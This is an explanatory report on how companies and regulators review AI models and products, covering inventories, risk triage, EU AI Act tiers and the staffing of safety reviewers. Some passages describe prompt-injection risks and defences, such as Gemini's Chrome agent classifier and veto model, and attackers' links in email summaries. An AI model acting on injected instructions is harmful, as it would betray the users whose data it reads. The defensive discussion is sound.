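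The same danger can come up in both a model and a product built on it. Google tested Gemini 3 for resistance to prompt injection and found that it had improved, but still built further defences into the Chrome agent that uses Gemini. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for injected instructions, a separate model can veto actions that don't match what the user wanted, and the user has to confirm payments. People reviewing only the model could not have judged these defences, because they are part of the browser.

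Separate reviews make sense because there are few enough models for people who know how the laboratory trained them to discuss each one at length, while application launches need a process that can handle large numbers. The handover between the two reviews is probably the weak point. If the model forum approves a model on the assumption that every application will ask before spending money, somebody has to tell every application reviewer about that assumption.

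### When a product can reuse the model's review

Both companies' arrangements save work only if an application's reviewers can rely on what the model's reviewers found. Suppose a company uses one model in two products, one that helps people write short stories and another that summarises patient records for hospital doctors. The argument for reusing the model's review in both depends on four premises.

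One premise is that the product runs the model the reviewers examined, with the same version, settings and filters. Both products could meet this condition at launch. But the hospital team may later switch off a filter because it blocks descriptions of injuries, which are common in patient records. After that, the review describes a configuration the hospital doesn't use.

The model's reviewers also need to have tested for the harm in question. They probably tested whether the model would explain how to make a weapon or write sexual material about children, and those tests cover much of what could go wrong with the story writer. But they may never have checked whether the model leaves a drug allergy out of a summary.

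The product's inputs also have to resemble the ones in the tests. Requests for stories look much like ordinary test prompts, but a patient record might be 80 pages of abbreviations and contradictory notes. An and colleagues found that just adding documents to a question can change how often a model answers unsafely.

Finally, the company has to check that a test result that was good enough for the model is also good enough for the product. Suppose 2% of the model's summaries contained a detail that was not in the source. People who write stories want invented details, but if the hospital product writes 500 summaries a day, about ten of them will contain something that isn't in the patient's record.

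The story writer can therefore reuse nearly all of the model's review. The hospital product can reuse some findings, such as those on weapons, as long as no change to its settings affects them. It still needs its own tests of accuracy. Reviewers have to record what they tested and under which settings, because the hospital's reviewer can't tell from a record of "model approved" alone which findings still apply.

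Microsoft's Copilot Health, which answers people's health questions using their own records and data from wearable devices, is a real case of this kind. Its team identified two risks that a general model test could easily miss. The product might rely on poor health sources or answer before it had the facts it needed. In Microsoft's example, a user asks about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. A test made of complete questions would never show whether the product asks about the flight. More than 250 clinicians, as well as members of the public, evaluated the product before release.

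Bank supervisors take a similar view of ordinary statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and advises banks to consider fresh analysis when they extend a model to a new use.

### What six model changes a year would cost

Each time the shared model changes, the fictional company with 200 applications has to decide again whether it can reuse its earlier reviews. If the model changes six times a year and reviewers spend two days on each application after each change, they need 200 × 6 × 2 = 2,400 days a year. A full-time reviewer works about 220 days a year, so this would take about 11 people. Re-reviewing only the 20 riskiest applications would take 20 × 6 × 2 = 240 days, or slightly more than one person.

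Under the cheaper plan, the other 180 applications receive a changed model a total of 1,080 times a year without a specialist checking the result. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a harmful fault, that is about 11 faults a year. The 20 riskiest applications would produce as many only if each change to them were nine times as likely to cause one. Most of the faults could therefore easily be in applications that nobody re-reviews, and the plan makes sense only if those faults are much less serious.

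The company could also change the model less often. With two larger updates a year, re-reviewing everything would take 800 days, but improvements, including some that make the model safer, might be delayed by nearly six months. Or the company could let each application keep the old model until its team is ready to test the new one. This spreads out the work, but it leaves several versions in use at once, and somebody has to keep track of which version each application runs.

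### What an inventory records, and what banks now have to do

An inventory is the company's list of its AI models, services and applications, with an owner for each. It differs from a log of reviews, which contains only what teams submitted. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, for example, can't show how many products never entered the process. To find those, a company has to compare the log with an inventory compiled from other sources.

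The 2011 banking guidance is still a good description of what an entry needs. It covered models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry gave the model's purpose, the products it was for, its expected or actual use, and any restrictions. The guidance also recommended listing the model's inputs and components, including any other models inside it. The fictional company needs that list when its shared model changes, so that a search for the model's name returns all 200 applications.

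The FDIC text also lists the people responsible, any exceptions to policy, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. An expiry date would be useful for AI products too, because someone would have to review the product again even if nobody had reported a change. A bank's business lines could keep their own lists, but one party had to maintain a list for the whole bank, and internal auditors were supposed to check that it was accurate and complete.

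People often cite this guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with a shorter text. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what the agencies rescinded, including the OCC's and FDIC's own versions of the guidance.

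The old text said banks should keep an inventory. The new one calls this "common industry practice", and its passage on inventories no longer mentions separate entries for variations or one party in charge of the inventory for the whole bank. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve says the guidance isn't enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

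The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers how banks list credit-scoring models, but not chatbots that talk to borrowers.

In November the OCC published a framework for its examiners that deals mostly with these newer systems (OCC, 2026). Citing a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what the law calls artificial intelligence. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Under the April guidance, software that only follows fixed rules isn't a model, so an inventory that lists only models could leave out the payment agent.

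The OCC's framework puts more weight on the use case, a particular job that a bank gives to a system. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use case before deployment and again after a material change. It may support this with a "complete inventory" that links each system's permitted use to its owner, origin, degree of autonomy and monitoring arrangements. The framework describes what banks may do and creates no new expectations for them.

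Banks still have a practical reason to keep such a list, because without one they would have trouble answering regulators' questions about their AI systems. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, though they don't prescribe particular practices. Orrick (2026) adds that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic models, and that the answers may shape what supervisors expect in future.

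### Products that are hard to list

Suppose a hospital uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little code, to make an agent that books appointments. Microsoft can review Copilot Studio, but the agent belongs to the hospital, which knows far more about how its staff and patients will use it. If Microsoft's own staff had built the same agent for the hospital, it would count as a custom solution under the Developer Chapter, though the risk to patients would be much the same. A platform company can't examine every agent its customers build, so it makes sense for the company to list the platform and the uses it permits, and for the customer to list the agent. Microsoft's Agent 365 helps customers' administrators manage their agents' identities and permissions.

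Microsoft's scheme covers a bought-in chatbot under the Deployer Chapter and in the asset registry. Keeping the registry entry accurate is harder, because the supplier may replace the model inside the chatbot. The Federal Reserve says suppliers may not share their code, data or methods, and recommends that banks monitor the results of bought-in models themselves. Its 2011 guidance also asked banks to plan for a supplier's model becoming unavailable. A company can also require suppliers to announce model changes in advance, which would prompt the entry's owner to update it.

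Some internal tools end up serving people outside the company too. Microsoft's Licensing Navigator answers more than 1,000 questions a week for hundreds of employees about the company's product licensing terms. It also supports outside partners through an assistant on a Microsoft partner site. An entry that described the tool as internal would leave out the partners who depend on its answers.

Tools that employees find for themselves may not appear in any inventory. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether banks have an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions. It argues that a policy against unapproved tools is only an instruction, and that governance requires evidence that people follow it. A company could look for unlisted tools in its network records and expense claims. Letting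 employees list a tool in two minutes would also help, because an analyst who expects a month of review for a script that tidies her notes probably won't report it.

An acquired company's product doesn't fit the usual definition of a release, because people are already using it when it arrives. It hasn't gone through the buyer's launch gate, so the buyer has to add it to the inventory at the time of purchase and mark it as unreviewed. Under the wording of Microsoft's two chapters, a product Microsoft bought would also change from a third party's application to Microsoft's own on the day of the purchase, even if the people who built it had left.

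Under the new banking guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete tells those involved about the model's limitations, and restricts its use or monitors it more closely in the meantime. The same approach could work for an acquired product, but the company would still have to catch up on the reviews. If an acquired start-up brought 30 AI features and each took 30 hours to examine thoroughly, the backlog would be 900 hours. That is more than half of one specialist's reviewing time for a year, so the company would have to decide which features to examine first.

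## Sorting products by risk

A company that buys a start-up with 30 unreviewed AI features has to decide which ones to examine first. This is triage, which means sorting releases by expected risk so that each gets a proportionate amount of review. Risk assessment comes later, when reviewers work out what could go wrong with a particular release, how likely and how serious that would be, and what would reduce the danger.

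Triage and specialist review are easy to confuse because both can end in a label such as "high risk". On a triage form, the label means only that specialists should look closely, and they may then find that the release is fairly safe. If triage wrongly clears a risky release, the mistake is harder to correct because no specialist looks at the release.

Triage also has to be quick. The fictional company's 20 specialists have 30,000 hours a year for 2,500 releases. If they spent three hours sorting each release, they would use a quarter of their time before reviewing anything. A short form filled in by the product team takes the specialists almost no time, but it contains only what the team knows and is willing to write down.

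### Four ways to sort, and what each one gets wrong

A company can sort products by use, so that a tool for ranking job applicants gets more review than one for choosing holiday destinations. This works badly for products without a specific use, such as a general chatbot whose stated purpose is conversation. People ask Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot, over 50 million health questions a day, and nearly one in five health conversations with Copilot involve someone assessing their own symptoms. If the review form covered only intended use, the chatbot would be ranked as less risky than a symptom checker with few users.

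Sorting by capability is more common for advanced models. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three abilities the company tracks: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously. A model rated low or medium can launch with appropriate safeguards, while one rated high or critical gets further review. By this method, a simple statistical model that decides which patients see a specialist first would rank lowest. It could not help anyone build a weapon, but its mistakes could delay someone's cancer treatment.

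The number of users is a useful but incomplete measure of a product's risk. Users are easy to count, and a fault in a popular product can harm more people, but the count leaves out people who are affected by a product without using it. Microsoft's Smart Impression, for example, drafts the summary of findings in radiologists' scan reports. Just over 100 radiologists tried it in a private preview, but the preview covered 40,000 reports, and a draft that left out a finding could have affected the patient's treatment.

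Finally, a company can give more review to whatever is new. Copilot Voice, which let people talk to Microsoft's chatbot, went through extra review in 2024 because speech brought risks that text did not, such as imitating a real person's voice. Since 2025 Microsoft has had an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives teams early guidance on abilities such as memory before a formal policy exists. But sorting by novelty would give too low a rank to a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, because the technology is familiar. It would also rank the fifth agent that can send email below the first, though the fifth may do as much harm.

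Microsoft uses three of these methods, sorting products by use, capability and novelty. A company could use all four and give extra review to any release that any of them flags. This would catch all the products in these examples, but it would also take a lot of specialists' time. If each method flagged a tenth of 2,500 releases, with no overlap, specialists would have to examine 1,000 releases. At 30 hours each, that would take all of their 30,000 hours.

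### How Microsoft's questions lead to requirements

In 2024, Microsoft's product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance. As the number rose to nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, the company changed its rules for setting risk levels and introduced the factual questions that now direct each team to its requirements. Microsoft says it also added quality checks to confirm that each release's assessment suits the product, but it gives no figure for how often these checks change the result.

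The fictional company might use the following questions.

| Question | What happens if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can the product do anything besides show text, such as send email? | The requirements for agents apply |
| Does it read customers' private files or messages? | The team tests for leaks and prompt injection |
| Can people under 18 use it? | The team tests for harm to children |
| Will anyone use it to decide on jobs, loans, medical care or public services? | A specialist reviews the release |

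The email summariser would get one "yes" answer because it reads private messages. If it could also send replies, it would get a second, and nobody would have to judge whether it had become "high risk".

The question about jobs and loans is harder to answer than the others, because the team has to predict what customers will do. Microsoft's three criteria for Sensitive Uses are similarly difficult to apply, because somebody has to decide when an effect on a person's life opportunities is "consequential" or an injury is "significant". A factual questionnaire only works if its writers have made most of those decisions in advance.

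In Microsoft's examples, a system that prioritises patients' access to healthcare meets the criterion on life opportunities, and a factory safety alert system meets the one on injury, presumably because workers who rely on it could get hurt if it fails to warn them. Microsoft also gives the example of cameras with computer vision in public spaces, which could restrict the right to assemble. The criteria also cover foreseeable misuse, so a team whose product recognises faces in photographs could not avoid review by stating that it was for sorting holiday pictures.

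A product classed as a Sensitive Use can still go ahead, but it must meet requirements set by the review, which often go beyond the standard ones. The Smart Impression team left the feature off by default and required radiologists to approve every draft before it could enter a patient's record.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI keeps a list of restricted uses and updates it from time to time. These uses are subject to specific limits, usually on developing or deploying the AI.

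Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or test a product for, or that it advises customers to avoid. The review's findings do not apply to these uses. Suppose the summariser's team tested whether summaries preserve the meaning of an email, and a manager then uses the summaries to rate her staff. The tests did not measure whether those ratings are fair. The team can warn customers against this use, but customers can easily ignore a warning. The Copilot Cowork agent has a stronger safeguard, since it refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance.

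The tier also affects who tests a product. In Microsoft's 2025 account, an independent central team attacks high-risk products by hand to find their weaknesses. The developers of other products generally do this themselves, and Microsoft reviews the results before launch. A high-risk product wrongly placed in a low tier therefore loses its independent testers as well as some scrutiny.

### What the Sensitive Use cases were

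Microsoft received about 450 Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026. More than 30% involved agents or other software that acts with some autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom solutions for particular customers. These groups can overlap, because a custom solution can also be an agent.

Nearly 21% of the custom solutions (only about 28 cases) were for healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (only about 13) were for financial services. According to Microsoft, health and life sciences had more Sensitive Use cases than any other field in 2024, and 77% of all cases that year used generative AI.

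Most of Microsoft's agents seem to have gone through ordinary review, so the ability to act apparently does not by itself make a release a Sensitive Use. About 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, or roughly 750, also involved agents. If slightly more than 30% of the 450 Sensitive Use cases did, that is about 140. The comparison is rough because Sensitive Use cases can include older kinds of AI. Cowork, which did qualify because it can act, works across a user's whole Microsoft 365 environment.

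### The EU's high-risk list

The European Union's 2024 AI Act also sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems must meet requirements in areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots, the main requirement is that people are told they are dealing with AI, and most other systems face few requirements. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces these levels to an abstract assessment by the EU's lawmakers and the European Commission, its executive. For example, lawmakers put hiring software in the high-risk group without looking at any particular product.

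The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if existing EU law requires an outside check of the product. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

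The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For regulated products and their safety components, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The Commission's draft guidelines were also late. They were due on 2 February 2026 but were published on 19 May, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

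The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not have a safety function, even inside a regulated product. It still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

A system with a use listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but one that scores the applicants would not, because systems that profile people are never exempt. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, decides whether it qualifies, but must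 document its reasoning beforehand and register the system in an EU database.

The Act and Microsoft's criteria can put the same product in different tiers. The Act's list depends mainly on what the provider intends the system for, while Microsoft also considers foreseeable misuse. A general office agent like Cowork has no obvious place in Annex III, but Microsoft gave it extra review. The law's advantage is that a product team cannot persuade its company to waive it, but lawmakers take years to change a list, while Microsoft can revise a questionnaire whenever a new kind of product appears. A company selling in Europe can treat the legal list as a minimum and add its own criteria. Microsoft is working on something similar, a shared internal definition of elevated risk that includes the legal categories.

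### What 90% accuracy means

Suppose that 250 of the fictional company's 2,500 releases are high-risk, and that its questionnaire correctly sorts 90% of them and 90% of the rest. It would then flag 450 releases. All these figures are invented, and the 450 matches Microsoft's number of Sensitive Use cases only by coincidence.

| | Flagged for specialists | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk releases | 225 | 25 | 250 |
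| Other releases | 225 | 2,025 | 2,250 |
| Total | 450 | 2,050 | 2,500 |

Half of the flagged releases are false alarms, even though the questionnaire classifies 90% of releases correctly. Ordinary releases outnumber high-risk ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of the ordinary releases produces as many flags as correctly flagging 90% of the high-risk ones. Specialists who notice that half of the flagged releases are harmless may start to take the flags less seriously.

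The questionnaire is still very useful. At 30 hours per review, the specialists have time for 1,000 thorough reviews a year. If they chose 1,000 releases at random, they would examine about 100 of the 250 high-risk ones. With the questionnaire, they examine 225 and spend 13,500 hours instead of 30,000.

The company could make the questionnaire stricter. Suppose a new version catches 240 of the high-risk releases but also flags 450 of the others. Specialists would review 240 more releases and find 15 more high-risk ones, spending 480 hours for each extra high-risk release they found. That may be worth it if the extra 15 are like the patient-ranking model, but not if they are borderline cases.

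To find out how many high-risk releases the company misses, it has to look among the 2,050 that the questionnaire cleared. If an auditor checked 100 of these at random, she would have about a 29% chance of finding none of the 25 misclassified releases. Without knowing the true number, the company could not conclude much from a clean result, because an audit of 100 would still find nothing about one time in 20 if 60 releases were misclassified. With a sample of about 240, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25.

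Checking a release's tier takes much less time than a full review. At two hours each, auditing 240 releases would take 480 hours, less than 2% of the specialists' time. On average the audit would find only about three of the 25 errors, so it is much more useful for measuring the questionnaire's errors than for correcting them. To catch more, the auditor could also search the cleared forms for words like "patient" or "applicant". She would need to keep those results separate, because including forms chosen for looking suspicious would inflate the estimate of the overall error rate.

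### When product teams classify their own work

The obvious objection is that the people who fill in the form benefit from a low risk tier. A product manager with a launch date is in effect choosing how closely others will check her work. She can understate the risk without lying. For example, if she is unsure whether hospitals will buy her product, she can write that it is for office workers and believe it.

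Factual questions reduce this problem because other people can check the answers. If a team states that its product cannot send email, software can compare that answer with the permissions the product requests. People also tend to agree more about facts than about judgements. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters separately sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They agreed most on duties to keep documents and least when judging whether a requirement concerned a risk specific to AI. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only indirect evidence about products, because the raters were sorting legal requirements.

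A team can also answer every question truthfully and still get a tier that is too low, by describing its product narrowly or splitting it into parts that look harmless. The Commission's draft guidelines try to prevent both. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, providers cannot use disclaimers or narrow descriptions to avoid the high-risk group. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, says the exemptions do not cover part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. A company could apply the same rule by asking on its own form what other products will use the output.

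Penalties might deter people from giving false answers. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that the EU's market authorities can penalise misclassification. But a penalty works only if there is a reasonable chance of getting caught. Suppose a low tier saves a team three weeks and the company audits 100 of its 2,050 cleared releases. A team that lied would have about a 5% chance of an audit, so a purely calculating manager would still gain by lying unless the penalty was a delay of more than 60 weeks. With 240 audits, a 26-week delay would be enough. Most managers are less calculating and would be ashamed to be caught. The company should also punish honest mistakes less harshly than lies, or teams will answer yes to everything and the specialists will have even more false alarms.

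Honest mistakes may be the larger problem. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to use an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. Researchers watched 11 of them work on their own real projects. Several misclassified their systems because, when the form asked about banned practices, they thought about how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. That mistake would tend to make a product look more dangerous, so a wish for a low tier can't explain it. A company could easily cause similar confusion by using one form based on intended purpose and another that includes misuse.

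The term "safety component" also caused trouble, partly because EU machinery law defined it differently. An engineer who knew the machinery-law definition could choose the wrong answer without noticing. Only half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool alone. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the one about existing product laws. Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but did not calculate what share of the classifications were right.

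The same study suggests some easy improvements. Users most often opened the examples of systems that experts had already classified, while the legal text was the least useful help. Users most valued having an expert to contact, but only six of the 67 clicked for the contact details. If that rate held for 2,500 releases, experts would get about 220 requests a year, which a small team could handle.

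*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres et al., 2024) tested whether better questions help people classify AI systems more accurately. Participants classified systems from a set of eight, first using a draft of the Act and then a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. The tree had 20 questions, but nobody had to answer more than 12. People without legal training became more accurate and much faster. Everyone used the tree second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

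Two of the eight systems had no single correct classification. A social robot for children with autism could be high-risk or limited-risk, and speech transcription software could be high-risk or minimal-risk. Hanif and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 40% of companies' AI systems are hard to classify under the Act. For products like these, an auditor who disagrees with a team has not necessarily found a mistake. The company could have two auditors classify each sampled release separately and rewrite the questions they often disagree on.

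## Central teams, product teams and champions

Triage determines how much review a release gets, but the company still has to decide who does it. It can use a central team of specialists who serve every product group, people inside the product groups, or both. Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon all use both but divide the work differently, so you can't tell much about how a company's review works from the word "centralised".

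### Four questions about any arrangement

It is more useful to ask who writes the rules, who runs the tests, who decides whether a release can launch, and who pays and promotes the reviewer.

| | Central design | Embedded design | A typical mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Central team | Each product group | Central team, with additions by product groups |
| Who tests? | Central team | Product group | Product group, with central tests for risky releases |
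| Who decides? | Central team | Product group's managers | Central team for risky releases, product group for the rest |
| Who pays and promotes the reviewer? | Central team | Product group | It varies from one reviewer to another |

The last question is easy to overlook because it isn't on any review form. Suppose fixing the email summariser's problem with attackers' links would delay the launch by three weeks. A central reviewer who asks for the delay annoys people she may not work with again until next year, but a reviewer employed by the email group has to ask her own manager, who writes her annual assessment, to break a promise. This could affect her judgement even if nobody pressures her.

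Where reviewers work doesn't determine who promotes them, since a group spread across ten buildings could still have one manager who sets everyone's pay. *Exploring the Shift*, an article on software security, notes that a company's security group may be at headquarters or a "federated collection" of people in engineering and elsewhere.

### Three kinds of embedded reviewer

An embedded reviewer may be a specialist on loan, who belongs to the central team but works with one product group for a while. The security advisers in Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle were in a similar position. A specialist on loan can object to a launch without much risk to her career, but when she moves on, she takes what she has learned about the product with her.

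The reviewer may also be a specialist who works full time for the product group. She has the most time to learn the product and can attend every design meeting, but the group's managers decide whether she gets promoted.

Finally, she may be a champion, a member of the product group who has extra training and guides colleagues through the safety requirements. Her main job is something else, such as programming. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls its champions Security Guardians. According to AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership*, each one spends an average of 3.5 hours a month on general security work, plus about four hours on each review. The general work alone comes to 42 hours a year. The fictional company's specialists each spend 1,500 hours a year on review, so about 36 champions would provide as many hours as one specialist.

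A company that says it has "embedded safety in every team" could mean any of these three arrangements. If it means champions, each team may get less than an hour a week of one person's time. AWS mentions placing security engineers in product teams as an alternative to champions, and thinks this can work better where reporting lines and accountability are the main concern.

### Microsoft's council, division leaders and champions

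The Responsible AI Council is at the top of Microsoft's arrangement. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council, whose members are corporate vice-presidents from engineering, sales and the business functions. Microsoft holds oversight meetings with the Council every quarter. Below the Council, selected leaders in each division put policy changes into practice, and champions in the product groups help their colleagues apply the Responsible AI Standard day to day. The Office of Responsible AI, a central team, runs the Sensitive Uses programme and advises product teams on the cases it covers.

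Product teams test most releases themselves, while central teams, including the AI Red Team, test those with the highest impact. Microsoft says that "product and assessment teams" jointly confirm that a team has dealt with its risks.

Microsoft's champions belong to the product groups, so managers in those groups presumably decide whether they are promoted. Many people in the programme have always done this work alongside another job. In May 2023, only about 37% of those who worked on responsible AI at Microsoft did so full time.

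The division leaders reduce the time the central team spends explaining rules. Suppose the Office of Responsible AI changes a rule about agents and 200 product teams each need an hour of help with it. If the Office instead helps ten division leaders for an hour each, it spends ten hours, though the leaders and champions still have to spend the other 200. But reports of problems from product teams also have to pass through more people. A champion who notices a worrying test result may tell her division leader, who may decide it isn't worth mentioning. Over the past year Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, so an employee can report a problem without going through her manager.

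People who work closely with customers also find cases for the central team. Members of Microsoft's responsible AI community who build custom systems submitted about 30% of the past year's Sensitive Use cases. A central team would have had trouble finding these cases by itself.

All this depends on training. More than 3,000 engineers have attended Microsoft's workshops on threat modelling for agents. Since January 2026, another internal programme has held over 45 sessions on responsible AI with more than 4,000 attendees, though that total may include some people more than once. Almost all employees (99%) have completed the company's business conduct course, which covers responsible AI. These numbers measure only how many people Microsoft has reached, and a champion who attended a workshop might still miss a prompt injection in her own product. Microsoft could test champions by giving them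 an old release with known faults and counting how many they find.

### IBM's focal points and Google's reviewers

IBM's AI Ethics Board, made up of senior people from across the company, sets policy and considers difficult cases. Each business unit has AI ethics "focal points", who are the first people to contact with a concern. They review proposed uses of AI and send the riskier ones to the board, which is much of the triage that Microsoft does with a questionnaire.

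Unlike a fixed form, a focal point can ask follow-up questions. If a team writes that its product is for office workers, she can ask whether any of those offices are in hospitals. But two focal points may judge the same product differently, and each screens products for her own unit, which may bias her. A company could combine the methods by having software sort releases into tiers and letting focal points move a release up a tier but never down.

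Google used to have a central team called Responsible Innovation, which checked projects against the company's AI Principles. In January 2024 *WIRED* reported that the team's leader had left and that Google was splitting the team up and moving staff to Trust and Safety, which deals with harmful content and abuse of Google's products.

Central review continued after the change. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), executives with expertise in responsible AI assessed a release's test results, safeguards and remaining risks before deciding whether it could launch. The following year's report still described central reviews by risk experts. Laurie Richardson, the vice-president for Trust and Safety, wrote the forewords to both reports, which fits *WIRED*'s account of where the work went. Neither report gives the number of reviewers, so it is unclear from them whether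 the reorganisation weakened review or only moved it.

Google's rules are mostly central too. Any application that generates audio or video must include a robust way to mark its output as AI-made, such as Google's SynthID watermark, and an application open to children may have to offer parental supervision. But several applications also have their own frameworks. The Gemini app, for example, has policy guidelines that describe how it should behave. Separate frameworks make sense for rules that would be meaningless elsewhere, such as a policy on how a chatbot should talk about suicide, which is essential for Gemini but irrelevant to a tool that predicts floods.

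### What a central team does better

A central team's main advantage is independence, because its members don't lose a bonus when a product launches late. At AWS the whole security organisation reports directly to the chief executive and meets the company's leaders every week, so a disagreement with a product group can reach someone senior to both sides.

Central teams are also more consistent. Suppose 20 product groups each decide how many of 50 test prompt injections may succeed. One group may accept four and another none, and a customer who uses both products can't tell that they meet different standards. A central reviewer who sees all 20 results can apply the same limit to each, and will notice if the same attack works on several products.

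Some skills are too scarce for every product team to have its own specialist. A company with two people who know how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon can't put one in each of 200 product teams. Even Microsoft sought some of this expertise outside the company, working with eight firms and government research institutes on dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

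Critics of central teams can reply that independence is of little use if the reviewer arrives late and doesn't understand the product. A central team can know less about each product as it covers more of them. Central teams also become bottlenecks. AWS found that security professionals took much longer to hire than other technical staff, and that its product teams grew faster however many security experts it hired.

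AWS moved the preparation for reviews into its product teams and kept the final review with central engineers. This takes much of the work off the central engineers, but they then rely on a Guardian's description of the system. They still make their own judgement, but the facts come from the product team, so they need to check some of those facts themselves, for example by testing two claims from each submission.

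### What embedded reviewers do better

Embedded reviewers know the product. The Copilot Chat fault with confidential emails, for example, affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders. An outside reviewer would probably have tested the policy on an email in the inbox and concluded that it worked. Someone who had worked on mailbox software for years would have been more likely to know that other folders might behave differently.

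They can also influence a design before anyone builds it, when a change such as keeping links out of summaries takes little work. Because they sit nearby, they can answer a question in the time it takes to write a request to another department.

However, a reviewer whose promotion depends on the product group may learn not to raise certain problems, and her knowledge of the product makes it easier for her to explain them away.

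This worry is much more serious at the end of a project than at the start. A champion who finds a fault at the design stage helps her team, because the fault is easier to fix then. The team's interests and the company's diverge only when fixing the fault would delay a launch that managers have already promised. A sensible company would therefore rely on embedded reviewers for early advice and on the central team for the final decision about risky releases. It could also ask the central team to write part of each embedded reviewer's annual assessment, so that a reviewer who caused a justified delay would have someone to defend her.

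### How many specialists and champions companies have

Software security has better staffing figures than AI safety, because the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a regular survey, has recorded them for years. Assessors interview a company's security staff and score the company by how many of about 130 activities it carries out, such as requiring code review for every project. The security firm Black Duck (2026) publishes the survey, and the latest edition covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers.

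The 130 companies in Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) had about 3,600 people in their central security groups, 7,500 champions and 270,000 developers, or one central specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36. Black Duck gave exactly the same totals for security professionals and developers in the following edition, although the number of companies had dropped to 121. It may have carried the totals over, so the 2023 figures are safer to use.

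The companies had about two champions for each central specialist. At that ratio, the fictional company with 20 specialists would have about 42 champions for its 200 applications, or one for every five. But few companies are close to the average. Fifty of the 130 had no champions. The other 80 averaged 93, but half of them had 40 or fewer, so a few very large programmes account for much of the total.

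Companies with champions tended to carry out more security activities. The top fifth of companies averaged 73.2 activities and the bottom fifth 22.3, and champions were much more common in the top fifth. It is unclear how much more common they were, because the 2023 report gives the figures as "more than 80%" against 20% in one place and 88% against 38% in another.

Black Duck admits that it doesn't have enough data to tell whether champions lead to higher scores or the reverse. Older security programmes have higher scores and are also more likely to have champions, so companies may acquire champions once their security is already good. The score is also slightly biased because starting a champions programme is one of the activities it counts, but that could add only a few points to the gap of 51. A bigger limitation is that the score counts activities rather than flaws, so a company could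 get credit for 73 activities that it carries out badly.

The use of champions may be declining. A summary of the 121-company edition of Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)* shows that 67 of the companies, or 55%, were creating or expanding a champions programme, and only 41 held training or events for their champions. In the 2026 edition, 55 of 111 companies, or about half, appear to have a programme. This doesn't prove that any company closed its programme, because companies join and leave the survey every year. In 2023, 23 joined and 23 left, and most of the newcomers had no champions.

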